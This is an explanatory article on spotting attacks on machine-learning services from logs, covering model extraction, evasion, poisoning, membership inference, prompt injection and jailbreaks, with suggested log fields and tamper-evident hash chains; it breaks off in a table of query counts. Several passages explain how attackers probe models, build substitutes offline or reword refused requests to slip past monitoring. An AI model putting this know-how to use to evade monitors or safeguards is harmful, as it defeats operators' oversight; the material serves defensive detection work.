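# Detecting attacks on machine-learning systems from logs: precursor and indicator events

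## What is being detected, and the difference between precursors and indicators

Machine-learning systems keep logs of who used them, when, and what came back. Detecting attacks from logs means searching them for signs that someone is trying to copy the model, fool it, corrupt it or pull private data out of it. A precursor is a sign that suggests an attack may come, while an indicator suggests that one is under way or has already happened. Both terms come from general computer security, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined them for teams that respond to break-ins, and they need some adjustment to fit machine learning.

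### A model offered as a service

Most of these attacks reach a model by the same route as its customers. The operator trains a model, puts it on a server and opens an account for each customer. A customer's program sends an input, such as a photo or a block of text, and the server returns the model's output. The output may be a label alone, a label with a confidence score or, for a language model, more text. An input and its output together make up a query. The customer never receives the model. Many operators also keep the inputs and any corrections customers send back, and retrain the model on them from time to time.

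Suppose a company checks photos for online marketplaces. Its model gives each photo one of ten labels, which are "permitted" and nine kinds of banned goods, such as weapons, medicines and counterfeits. The service has 10,000 accounts, and an ordinary account sends about 100 photos a day, so the model receives about a million queries a day. Customers can correct labels they disagree with, and the company retrains the model every week on the corrected photos. An event is anything observable that happens on the service, such as a query, a login, a new account or a correction.

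### The attacks

Evasion means changing an input so that the model gives a wrong answer that the attacker wants. Someone selling fake handbags might adjust the pixels of a photo too slightly for a person to notice, until the model returns "permitted". Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example.

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by collecting its answers to many queries. Training another model on those answers is usually called distillation. An attacker may want the copy itself, for example a competitor who wants to save the cost of labelling photos, or may use it for another purpose.

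In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn from the model's answers whether a given record was in its training data. The harm depends on what the data contains. If a model was trained on the patients of one cancer clinic, for example, learning that a person's record was in the data amounts to learning their diagnosis.

Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data so that the model later produces wrong results. On the photo service, a group of accounts could use the correction button to mark one kind of knife as "permitted", week after week, until the retrained model labels it that way too.

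Language models are open to two more attacks, prompt injection and jailbreaks. Prompt injection is possible because these models receive instructions and data in the same stream of text. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email that the model will process, and the model may follow them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, maps these and several rarer attacks onto the parts of an AI system. One rarer attack is the energy-latency attack, which uses inputs chosen to make the model slow and expensive to run.

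Nearly all of these attacks can run through requests that the operator has agreed to answer, and that is why people reading ordinary security logs miss them. A team watching a web server looks for things that should never happen: a wrong password tried two hundred times, or a known piece of malicious code in an upload. The handbag seller logs in with the right password, sends valid image files, pays the bill and gets a normal reply. No single line in the log is wrong. Fifty thousand such lines from one account in three days may well be an attack, but someone has to put the lines side by side to see it. (Prompt injection and clumsy evasion can sometimes show in a single input. A conventional server log still doesn't help much, because it typically records that a request took place and how large it was, and leaves out what the input contained.)

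### NIST's definitions

NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (SP 800-61 Revision 2, August 2012) defines a precursor as "a sign that an incident may occur in the future" and an indicator as "a sign that an incident may have occurred or may be occurring now". Both definitions are in the guide's chapter on detection, which Saylor Academy reprints as *NIST SP 800-61*.

NIST gave three examples of precursors: web server logs that show someone using a vulnerability scanner, the announcement of a new exploit against the organisation's mail server, and a group's threat to attack the organisation. Only the scan would appear in the organisation's own logs. NIST gave more examples of indicators, including an antivirus alert, repeated failed logins from an unfamiliar system, a filename with strange characters, and unusual network traffic.

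In the same chapter, NIST warned that most attacks have no precursor that the target could detect. When an organisation does detect one, it has a chance to change its defences before the attack, or at least to watch the likely target more closely. Indicators, however, are "all too common", and an organisation may receive thousands or even millions of alerts a day from its intrusion sensors.

The precursors translate to the photo service fairly easily. The equivalent of the vulnerability scanner might be an account that sends a few odd test images for each of the ten labels. The equivalent of the mail server exploit might be a newly published attack on the openly available model that the company built its own on. The indicators translate less well, because most of NIST's examples are suspicious on their own, while most signs of an attack on a model stand out only when compared with a baseline,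 a record of normal behaviour. The one NIST example that also needs a baseline is the departure from typical traffic.

### What Revision 3 did with the two words

NIST's current guidance does not use "precursor" and "indicator" as a pair. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is Revision 3 of the guide, which replaced Revision 2 in April 2025. Nelson and colleagues rewrote the whole guide because the details of incident response now change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for one fixed document to cover. They arranged general recommendations under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, including Detect, and dropped the lists of example signs.

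The word "precursor" does not appear in Revision 3. "Indicator" appears almost only in the term "indicators of compromise". It is used on its own once, in advice to take outsiders' reports seriously, where the example is a user who finds a service unavailable. Under Detect, organisations should monitor for "anomalies, indicators of compromise, and other potentially adverse events" and then analyse what they find.

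The glossary entry for indicators of compromise covers observable traces showing that an attack is imminent, is in progress or may already have succeeded. The term now includes signs from before an attack, but "imminent" is narrower than "may occur in the future", the earlier wording for precursors. In 2012, news of an exploit counted as a precursor even if nobody had yet used it against the organisation. In Revision 3, such news falls under threat intelligence and vulnerability disclosures, which have their own entries. Nelson and colleagues still recommend finding incidents early in an attack, which was the purpose behind the term "precursor", and they observe that the signs may be clearer later, when the damage may also be much larger.

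The 2012 terms, precursor and indicator, remain more useful to the operator of a model. Copying that may lead to fraud next week calls for different work from fraud that happened yesterday, and a single term for both hides the difference. Revision 3 does help with models in its definition of an incident, taken from a 2014 US federal law, which includes violations of acceptable use policies as well as harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the photo company's terms forbid customers to train a rival model on its labels, fifty thousand queries can together amount to an incident even though the server was right to answer each one. If the terms don't address this, it is harder for the company to argue that the queries were an incident.

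### The split applied to machine learning

Whether an event on a model service is a precursor or an indicator depends on which attack the operator has in mind. For example, when an attacker extracts a model in order to evade it, the queries are an indicator of extraction and a precursor to evasion. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes this sequence. An attacker who cannot inspect a model sends it carefully selected inputs and uses the predictions to build a local copy, called a substitute. The attacker then searches for adversarial examples on the substitute, which are likely to work on the original too because different models share many of their errors.

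Suppose the handbag seller opens an account on the photo service on Monday. From Tuesday to Thursday the account sends 50,000 photos, where an ordinary account would have sent about 300, and the seller stores every label. On Friday the seller trains a substitute model at home, and over the weekend tests thousands of small alterations to the handbag photo on it. None of this work appears in the company's logs. The following Monday the seller uploads one altered photo, and the company's model labels it "permitted".

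On Wednesday evening, the burst of queries in the log is an indicator of extraction, because the copying is under way and perhaps half the labels have already been sent. The same log entries are a precursor of evasion, because nobody has fooled the model yet. Blocking the account would stop further copying but wouldn't recover the labels already sent. The company still has until Monday to prevent the evasion. An operator who files the burst only under extraction may close the case once the account is blocked, and overlook the more damaging attack, which hasn't started yet.

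The other events in the story can be classified the same way. The new account on the first Monday is at most a weak precursor of extraction, since honest customers open accounts too. The altered photo is an indicator of evasion. If the company catches it without having noticed the burst, the photo is also a late indicator of extraction, and a reason to search the previous weeks' logs for signs of the attacker practising. The burst could also point to a third attack, since Papernot notes that a model can be the basis for attacks that recover sensitive training data. Or the burst may be innocent, since a large marketplace moving its back catalogue onto the service would produce much the same log.

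| Event on the photo service | Indicator of | Precursor of |
|---|---|---|
| One account sends 50,000 varied photos in three days | Extraction | Evasion, or a privacy attack, using the copy |
| One account sends forty slightly different versions of one photo | Attempted evasion | Successful evasion |
| New accounts "correct" hundreds of photos of one kind of knife | Poisoning | That knife passing as "permitted" after the weekly retraining |
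| One account sends many photos that match training photos | Membership inference | Exposure of whoever supplied them |
| Someone publishes an attack on the model the company built on | Nothing yet | Evasion |

When a user of a language model service rewords a refused request thirty times, the repeated requests are an indicator of an attempted jailbreak and a precursor of a successful one.

Evasion may leave precursors more often than an ordinary break-in does, even though NIST remarks that most attacks have none. An attacker who can't see inside a model has to learn about it somehow, and querying it is the obvious way. This is an inference from how the attack works, not a measured rate. The attacker can also skip the queries, because errors carry over from one model to another. An adversarial example built on an unrelated model may work on the first try, leaving one odd photo in the log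 and no precursor.

### Where the idea of logging for these attacks came from

Papernot, then at Google Brain, argued for audit logs in a keynote talk at a security workshop in October 2018. The talk applied Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's classic design principles for secure systems to machine learning. One of these principles, compromise recording, is that reliably recording a breach can sometimes replace a more elaborate mechanism for preventing it. Papernot thought this was especially relevant to services such as search engines and spam filters, which barely check who is using them and so can't simply turn attackers away.

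Under the proposal, the operator starts from the security requirements, works out what information would reveal a violation, and logs it. An analyser then searches the logs for violations. In the most concrete example, which concerns membership inference, the service logs each query whose input is identical or very close to a training record, and a large number of these within a short time suggests an attack. This rule can raise false alarms on any service that retrains on its users' data. On the photo service, for example, a marketplace that resubmits its old listings would trigger it without intending an attack.

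Papernot wrote that auditing for machine learning was still largely an open problem. Attackers would target the logs themselves, so operators had to make them tamperproof. It was unknown whether anyone could detect extraction by an attacker working under certain constraints, and unclear how to tell an attacker's reconnaissance queries from a legitimate user's. This last problem matters most to anyone building such monitoring, because it means that any rule for raising an alert (a message that someone or something should look) will be wrong some of the time.

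Three figures describe how wrong:

- The detection rate is the share of real attacks that raise an alert.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent accounts or queries that raise an alert.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks.

Suppose 10 of the photo service's 10,000 accounts belong to attackers, and a rule flags 60 accounts, 8 of them attackers. The rule catches 8 of the 10 attackers, a detection rate of 80%, and wrongly flags 52 of the 9,990 honest accounts, a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. Its precision is only 8 in 60, about 13%, because attackers are so rare. Loosening the rule to catch the last two attackers would probably flag more honest customers too. Papernot describes this trade-off for filters against adversarial examples, where catching more of them often means rejecting more legitimate inputs.

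Two years after the talk, hardly anyone seemed to be doing this. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a Microsoft study, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only 5 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only 6 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst explained the priorities: "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box."

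On the central question, whether organisations had the right tools to secure their models, the paper gives two figures. The introduction has 25 of 28 without them. The detailed findings have 22 of 25, with three government bodies not giving a satisfactory answer. The figures agree if the introduction counts those three as lacking tools, which is a generous reading of silence, but the picture is bleak with either. Asked to name the one attack that would hurt them most, 10 organisations chose poisoning and 6 chose model stealing, with 3 for membership inference and 2 for adversarial examples. (The answers in that table add up to 29, one more than there were organisations, so the small differences mean little.)

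The sample is weighted heavily towards security-conscious fields, leaves out startups and comes mostly from the United States and Europe. It also predates the boom in language model services, so it can't show what operators do today. The advice on logging has lasted better. Siva Kumar and colleagues credit Papernot with the original idea, which is for developers to identify the "high impact activities" in their system, carry out the attacks that would harm the organisation against their own model, and check that the resulting events can be traced back to the attack. They should then export those events to security analysts' existing software for collecting and searching logs.

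The final step addresses a complaint repeated across the interviews, that security engineers mostly had no way to detect or respond to an attack on a model. Siva Kumar and colleagues call machine-learning environments "illegible" to these engineers. A query log that only the machine-learning team can read is of little use to the security analyst on duty.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises operators to monitor and log their users' queries in principle 3.2 of its *Principles for the security of machine learning*. In Revision 3 of NIST's general guide to incident response, Nelson and colleagues mention AI only once, in a list of other kinds of risk that should inform decisions during an incident. In May 2026 NIST set out a plan to update incident response for attacks on AI.

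## Deciding which events to log and what each record holds

A service produces far more events than anyone could read, and every record takes up storage and may contain private data, so the operator has to choose in advance which events are most likely to reveal an attack. The example photo company is now twice its earlier size. Its 20,000 accounts send 2 million photos a day, and the model assigns one of the nine prohibited labels to 2% of them, or 40,000. All figures for the company are illustrative.

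### From attacks to events

The operator starts from the attacks and works towards the events, in four steps:

1. List the attacks that would hurt this particular service.
2. Split each attack into stages.
3. Ask which stages touch the service.
4. Name the event that each of those stages leaves in a log.

*Log-based software monitoring* (2019), a survey of research on logs, reports that Barse and Jonsson studied the traces of attacks in 2004 to find out what data an intrusion detector needed. It also covers work by Abad and colleagues, who found that different attacks show up in different logs and that some aren't evident in any single log. A model service that records new accounts in one place and queries in another has the same problem. Both records need a shared account number so that they can be matched.

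The list in the first step depends on the business. The photo company would put evasion at the top, because its customers pay it to keep banned goods off their sites. It might rank membership inference low if all its training photos came from public listings. A hospital would probably reverse that order.

An operator can borrow the attack stages from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit, also publishes ATT&CK, an older catalogue that security teams use for attacks on ordinary company networks. Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed extending MITRE's framework to machine learning in 2020, and ATLAS dates from 2021. According to *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE guide to securing systems that use AI, ATLAS draws on observed attacks and on demonstrations by researchers and red teams, who attack a system with its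 owner's permission.

In ATLAS, a tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The May 2026 release has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. Fourteen tactics come from ATT&CK, and the other two, AI model access and AI attack staging, are specific to AI. In AI model access, the attacker gains query access to the model or obtains its weights, the numbers that training produced. In AI attack staging, the attacker prepares the attack, for example by training a substitute model or altering an image. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) lists the tactics in rough order but warns that attackers skip some and repeat others.

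In the handbag seller's attack, opening the account is resource development, the burst of queries is AI model access, the work on the substitute is AI attack staging, and the final upload is impact. Reading a company blog post beforehand to learn which open model the service is built on would be reconnaissance. The staging happens outside the service, so the service can't log it, and the blog visit would leave only an ordinary page view.

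ATLAS can't replace the operator's own list. In 2025 Kiribuchi and colleagues named five kinds of attack that it lacked, including prompt stealing and property inference (learning some general fact about the training data). ATLAS also includes techniques that an operator may never encounter. MITRE has since added a filter for the maturity of each technique, which helps separate well-evidenced techniques from speculative ones (Cunningham, 2026). *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends using ATT&CK for the ordinary steps around an attack, such as stealing a customer's password.

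The table applies the four steps to the photo service and, in its last three rows, to a language model service. Most of the stages are ATLAS tactics.

| Attack | Stage | Event in the log | Precursor or indicator | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Resource development | Twelve accounts open within an hour and share one payment card | Precursor | An agency sets up accounts for its clients |
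| Extraction | AI model access | An account sends varied photos at many times its usual rate | Indicator | A shop uploads its back catalogue |
| Extraction with a stolen account | Initial access | An account logs in from a new network, then starts bulk queries | Precursor, then indicator | The customer has changed hosting company |
| Evasion | AI attack staging | An account sends dozens of near-copies of one photo | Indicator of an attempt, precursor of success | A seller keeps re-cropping a photo that the model rejected |
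| Evasion | Impact | A shopper reports a banned item that the model had labelled "permitted" | Indicator | The model made an ordinary mistake |
| Membership inference | Exfiltration | Many inputs match training photos | Indicator | A marketplace resubmits old listings |
| Poisoning | Resource development | New accounts make the same unusual correction | Indicator of poisoning, precursor of wrong labels after retraining | The model really is wrong about that item |
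| Energy-latency attack | Impact | Photos take far longer to process than others of the same size | Indicator | A server is overloaded |
| Prompt injection | Initial access | The model reads a web page, then makes a tool call unrelated to the user's request | Indicator | The model took an odd route to a legitimate goal |
| Jailbreak | Privilege escalation | A safety filter blocks one account's reworded request again and again | Indicator of an attempt, precursor of success | A nurse asks about overdoses and the filter is too strict |
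| Extraction (distillation) | AI model access | An account sends thousands of prompts built on one template and asks for long answers | Indicator | A company is testing the model before buying |

The innocent explanations also help the operator choose what to record. If one would look the same in the log as the attack, the operator has to add a field or accept the false alarms. For example, a program that resends a photo after a network failure produces identical files, while an attacker's versions differ slightly. To tell them apart, the company needs a fingerprint of each photo (a short code calculated from the file) and a note of whether the reply arrived. An overloaded server slows everyone's photos, so an account's processing times are only useful when compared with those of other accounts.

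### Whether evasion has to begin with probing

The evasion rows matter most to the photo company, and the row about near-copies assumes that the attacker practises on the service first. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) supports this assumption, arguing that attacks "must necessarily issue multiple probing queries" before the evasion itself. A real service can watch its users for such repeated guesses. A login page, for example, locks an account after a few wrong passwords, so it doesn't have to survive unlimited guessing. Researchers usually test a defence against an imagined attacker who can query the model without limit while nobody watches, so a defence counts only if the model itself withstands every attack.

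In one experiment, researchers measured how many queries it takes to fool a common type of image classifier, trained on a standard set of small photos in ten classes. In each of 100 trials, they took a photo that the model had classified correctly and altered it until the model got it wrong. One method, the Square attack, needs only the model's confidence scores. It adds random square patches of noise and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake. It succeeded in every trial, after about 63 queries on average. It needed about 72 against a model hardened by adversarial training (training on adversarial examples as well as normal photos).

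The other method, projected gradient descent, uses the model's weights to calculate how to change each pixel. It needed about 7 queries against the ordinary model and 21 against the hardened one. With both methods, each query closely resembled the one before. A simple detector that compared each new photo with the previous 50 caught the Square attack in 87 of 100 trials on the hardened model.

Only the Square attack's figures are relevant to a query log, because projected gradient descent requires the weights, and an attacker who has them can run the model out of the operator's sight. The Square attack's 72 queries would appear in the log, but an ordinary account on the photo service sends more than that in a day. A rule that counts queries would miss them, and the company would need the fingerprints to notice that they were all versions of one photo. A real attack on the service would probably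 take more queries, because any wrong label ended a trial, while a seller gains nothing if a handbag's label changes from "counterfeit" to "weapon".

Eykholt and colleagues also looked at four case studies from ATLAS, and these support a weaker claim than the one about probing the service:

- Researchers sent large numbers of emails through Proofpoint, an email security company, and read the spam scores that it attached to them. They trained a copy of the filter on the scores and worked out on the copy how to get past it.
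- Kaspersky's researchers did much the same to their own company's malware detector.
- Clearview AI, a face recognition company, left source code and passwords on a misconfigured server. Anyone who found them could have downloaded details of the model and experimented privately.
- Two fraudsters in China fed deepfake videos into the face recognition of a tax system. As Eykholt and colleagues describe it, the model ran in an app on the fraudsters' phone, which let them try as often as they liked.

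An attacker has to experiment on something, but it doesn't have to be the operator's service. In the Proofpoint and Kaspersky cases, the probing went through the operator's service, where the operator could have logged it. With Clearview's model and the tax app, the attacker could have done it on their own equipment.

### Attacks that leave nothing in the service's log

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists eleven kinds of access that an attacker may have. Only two consist of querying the model. The others include having a copy of the model, having data similar to its training data, and being able to alter an object in front of a camera.

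An attacker can use similar data to build a substitute model without querying the service. The handbag seller could collect product photos from the web, label them by hand and train on those, leaving only the final upload in the log. The NCSC warns that this works especially well when the victim adapted a publicly known model, because the attacker can start from the same one and produce a model very close to the target. Eykholt and colleagues concede that an attacker can also collect labels for a substitute with normal-looking queries and do all the suspicious work offline.

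Some attackers don't need a substitute either. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues that found no use of the published attack algorithms in phishing pages. The criminals blurred or cropped images and misspelled words instead. Tricks like these come from general experience and may work with little or no practice on the target.

An attacker can develop an attack without using a service when the model's weights are public. If the photo company published its model, the seller could test a million alterations at home and upload the one that worked. Someone who jailbreaks an open language model on their own computer never contacts the developer. When a developer publishes a model and also sells access to it, people may be attacking the model even if the developer's logs show no attacks.

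Poisoned data is even harder to find when the poisoning happened before the company collected it. Suppose an attacker posts thousands of knife photos with misleading captions on public websites, and the company later gathers them for training. No account sent the photos and no one pressed the correction button, so the query log looks normal until the retrained model starts letting knives through. Even then, the log contains only the effect of the poisoning.

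To trace an attack back to poisoned training data, the company needs a different record, one that holds the source, collection date and fingerprint of every training item and lists the items used to train each version of the model. Eykholt and colleagues cite 2022 work by Shan and colleagues on doing this tracing after the damage appears. The company also needs to keep its old training data, because it can trace little without it.

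Logging queries is still useful, because attackers who practise on the service are easier to catch. But a lack of precursors doesn't show that the service is safe, so the company also needs to log events that follow a successful attack, such as shoppers' complaints and the results of human rechecks of a random sample of "permitted" photos.

### What one record holds

The NCSC recommends collecting both the content of queries and the metadata around them, such as how often they arrive. For the photo service, one record might look like this:

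| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 December 2026, 14:07:31.482 UTC | Order and rate of queries |
| Account and access key | Account 48213, key 2 | Grouping queries by customer, finding a stolen key |
| Network origin | 203.0.113.24 and the name of the network's owner | Linking accounts that one person controls |
| Model version | Week 48 | Repeating the query on the same model |
| Input | Two fingerprints, file type, 204 kB | Finding repeated or similar photos |
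| Output | "Counterfeit" 0.81, "permitted" 0.16 | Label counts, movement towards another label |
| Detail returned | Label only | Knowing what the attacker learned |
| Safety-filter results | File check passed, similarity score 0.12 | Finding near misses as well as blocked inputs |
| Processing time | 41 milliseconds | Finding energy-latency attacks |

The model version is easy to leave out of a record. The company retrains the model every week, so the same photo may get one label on Friday and another on Monday. Without the version, an analyst can't tell whether the label changed because an attacker altered the photo or because the company retrained the model.

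The log should hold more detail about the output than the customer receives. The NCSC suggests that ordinary users may need only a simple classification, while the operator keeps the finer detail for internal audit. In this example, the seller sees only "counterfeit", while the company's analyst can see the score for "permitted" climb from 0.16 to 0.44 over thirty versions of the photo.

In an annex to its guideline on technical measures for AI security, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) suggests countering images designed to overload a classifier by setting a limit based on how long normal inputs take to process. A company needs to log normal processing times to set this limit.

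The log for a language model needs more fields. The operator should record the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in each prompt and answer, because long answers are more useful to someone training a copy of the model and take more computation to produce. Each record also needs a conversation number so that the operator can review the turns together. The ministry describes attacks in which the user changes a question slightly each turn until the model stops refusing, and each turn may look harmless on its own. Some services can also return the probability of each word, which the ministry notes can help an attacker extract the model, so the log should show who requested these probabilities.

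Records of tool calls should be the most detailed. Many language models can call other software to search a database, send an email or run a command. In the ministry's example, the model turns a request to delete every file on a system into a command, which the surrounding software runs with administrator rights. For each call, the log should hold the tool's name, the exact instructions, the permissions in force and the result. It should also identify any web page or document the model had just read, because an injected instruction would come from there.

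The log also records events other than queries. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, lists the minimum events to log, beginning with starting, stopping and pausing the logging itself. An intruder who can switch off the log has little reason to falsify it, so a ten-minute gap needs an explanation. The list also includes changes to users and their rights, new data, and each training run or new version of the model. The photo company would add logins, new accounts and corrections.

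Field names should stay the same from year to year and match those in the security team's other software. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommend writing detection rules for models in a common format such as Sigma, which security analysts use to share rules. A company can't use a shared rule if its log names the fields differently.

### Full inputs or fingerprints

At 1 kB per record, 2 million queries a day produce 2 GB of logs daily, or 360 GB in 180 days, which fits on one ordinary disk. A photo averages 200 kB, so storing the photos as well would add 400 GB a day, or 72 TB over 180 days. Many companies could afford this, but the photos are also the most sensitive data the company handles, and an intruder would find them all in one place.

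A fingerprint avoids most of this, and the company needs two kinds. A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte code. Identical files always give the same code, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, so the hash finds only exact repeats. A similarity fingerprint gives the same or nearly the same code for photos that look alike, so it exposes dozens of versions of one handbag photo.

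The drawbacks of logging only a fingerprint appear only during an investigation, when an analyst can't see what the original photo showed, run it through last month's model again, or try a newer, better detector on it. Fingerprints made with a plain hash are also less private than they seem. Anyone who has a particular photo can hash it and check whether it appears in the log, and someone can guess a short text prompt by hashing likely sentences until one matches. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, provided the company stores the key separately from the log.

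As a compromise, the photo company could keep the records with their fingerprints for 180 days, all photos for 7 days, and photos connected with an alert for 180 days. Seven days of photos take 2.8 TB. If alerts cover one photo in a thousand, those photos add 72 GB over 180 days. Including the records, the total is about 3.2 TB instead of more than 72 TB. The handbag seller sent the first photo on a Tuesday and the altered one the following Monday, so an analyst who noticed the altered photo that day would still have both photos. An analyst who noticed it two weeks later would have only their fingerprints, unless the burst had already raised an alert.

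If the company wants a smaller store, a random sample of all photos is better than just the 2% that the model labels as prohibited, which take 8 GB a day. A successful adversarial photo is by definition among the other 98%, so keeping only the 2% would discard the photos that matter most in an evasion.

### Retention and privacy

The company should keep its records for longer than it usually takes to discover an attack. Poisoning requires the photo service to keep them longest, because an attacker could make a few corrections a week for months before the model's behaviour changed enough for anyone to notice. The NCSC wants operators to have the data to investigate a compromise even if they don't identify it immediately.

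Privacy is a reason to log less, because photos may show faces, homes and documents, and network addresses can identify people. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* accepts the logging of queries and outputs only where data protection allows it, if necessary without a reference to the user, and calls for storing metadata about users apart from their requests. The photo company could do this by giving each account a random number in the query log and keeping the list that matches numbers to names in another system. Monitoring rules work just as well on the numbers. An analyst investigating an alert can ask for the name, and that request is also logged.

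Removing customers' names from the query log doesn't always hide who they are, as the *Guideline* also notes, because their queries can identify them. An account that submits only one brand's handbags probably belongs to that brand. Access to the log should therefore be limited even when the names are removed.

Some customers, such as law firms and hospitals, may insist on a contract under which the operator retains none of their data. The operator can still examine each query as it arrives, compare the input with recent fingerprints held in memory, update the account's totals and then discard the input. Even at 1 kB each, the last 50 fingerprints for all 20,000 accounts would take up only 1 GB. Only the totals remain afterwards, such as 104 queries on Tuesday, 3 prohibited queries and no similar photos.

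The contract's wording determines whether the operator may keep even those totals or the fingerprints, and this is better settled before signing than during an attack. The contract could define security records separately from customer data, or let the operator keep inputs connected with an alert for 30 days. Without such an exception, an analyst who receives an alert has no supporting records and can do little except ask the customer. These accounts would also be very useful to an attacker, so the operator might offer them only to customers whose identity it has checked.

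### Making changes to the log visible

An intruder who reaches the log can delete evidence of the attack. *Strategies for Intrusion Monitoring in Cloud Services* (2024) describes the usual arrangement in cloud systems, where every machine sends its records to a central log server, and notes that this makes the server an attractive target. Adding a second log server only partly solves the problem, because if an intruder alters the records on one, the operator may not be able to tell which copy is correct.

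Chained hashes can settle such a dispute. The company numbers its records $r_1, r_2, r_3$ and so on, and calculates two hashes for each:

$$d_i = H(r_i), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, d_i)$$

Here $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, $h_0$ is a fixed starting value, and the two bars mean that one code follows the other. The hash $d_i$ depends only on record $i$, while $h_i$ depends on that record and every record before it. If an intruder changes record 500, $d_{500}$ changes, and so do $h_{500}$ and all later values in the chain. Deleting a record or swapping two also changes the chain values from that point on.

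An intruder who controls the whole log server could recalculate the chain after making the change. To guard against this, the company copies the latest value of $h$ every hour to a separate system that the log server's administrators can't alter. Anyone can later recalculate the chain and compare it with the saved values. If two log servers disagree, the one whose records reproduce the saved values is intact. The photo service receives about 83,000 queries an hour, so an intruder could still rewrite roughly that many of the latest records unnoticed. Saving the value every minute reduces this to about 1,400.

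The two-step calculation also lets the company delete old records. It can erase $r_i$ after 180 days, or when a customer is entitled to have it erased, and keep $d_i$ so that the chain can still be verified. Each record should include a random number that is erased with it. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents of a short record and check the guess against $d_i$.

The method reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it. A company that finds a broken chain knows that someone changed the log and roughly what period the changed records come from, but it can't recover their original contents without an intact copy. The chain also doesn't help if an intruder controls the server that writes the records, because the intruder can then add false records without breaking the chain.

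### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require logging for two groups of high-risk systems. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, hiring and policing. The second is AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys.

The EU has postponed the duty for both groups. For Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For Annex I, the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets the date at 2 August 2028. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply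 by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page. The records should help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. For most systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, according to aai-institute's *Record-keeping* guide.

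Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* summary. Other laws, especially on data protection, can affect the period. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. A 180-day setting would be slightly too short, since six calendar months last 181 to 184 days. The photo company probably has no such duty, because checking listings for banned goods isn't among the uses in Annex III.

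A log can satisfy the Act and still be poor at revealing attacks. For remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for wanted faces, the Act requires the log to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. If someone wore a printed pattern to avoid being matched and it worked, a log that held only this minimum would leave out the image that shows the attack.

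## Query volume, rate and timing

Query volume is the easiest sign of an attack to monitor, because it requires only an account number and a time from each record. Attackers who query a model to learn about it increase that volume by an amount that depends heavily on the attack.

### How many queries attacks take

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied several models built on BERT, an early language model from Google, by sending them Wikipedia text or random strings of words. Copying a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative took 67,349 queries and cost about $62. When the service returned labels without probabilities, the copy's accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points.

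Evasion takes many more queries when the model's confidence scores are hidden. The Square attack, which fooled a hardened classifier in about 72 queries, reads those scores after each change to the image. An attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether a change helped until the label flips. They usually start from a photo that already gets the wanted label and move it step by step towards the image they want misclassified. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) gives results for this kind of search at 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries per image.

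Membership inference can take only one query per record. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) describes a version in which the attacker compares the model's confidence on a record with a cut-off. Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker who sees only labels can instead measure how far a record must change before its label does. This takes about as many queries as evasion.

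Attackers now run far larger campaigns against language models. Anthropic describes three against its Claude models in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and several more in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Both reports rely on the company's own counts and attributions. Copying a narrow skill takes far fewer queries. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) trained a small model on 3,000 answers to maths problems and raised its score on a school maths test by 10.4 points.

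| Attack | Queries | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of a sentiment classifier | 67,349 | 91.4% accuracy (original 93.1%) | Krishna and colleagues, 2019 (history) |
| Extraction of a yes-or-no question answerer | 9,427 | 66.8% accuracy (original 76.1%) | Krishna and colleagues, 2019 (history) |
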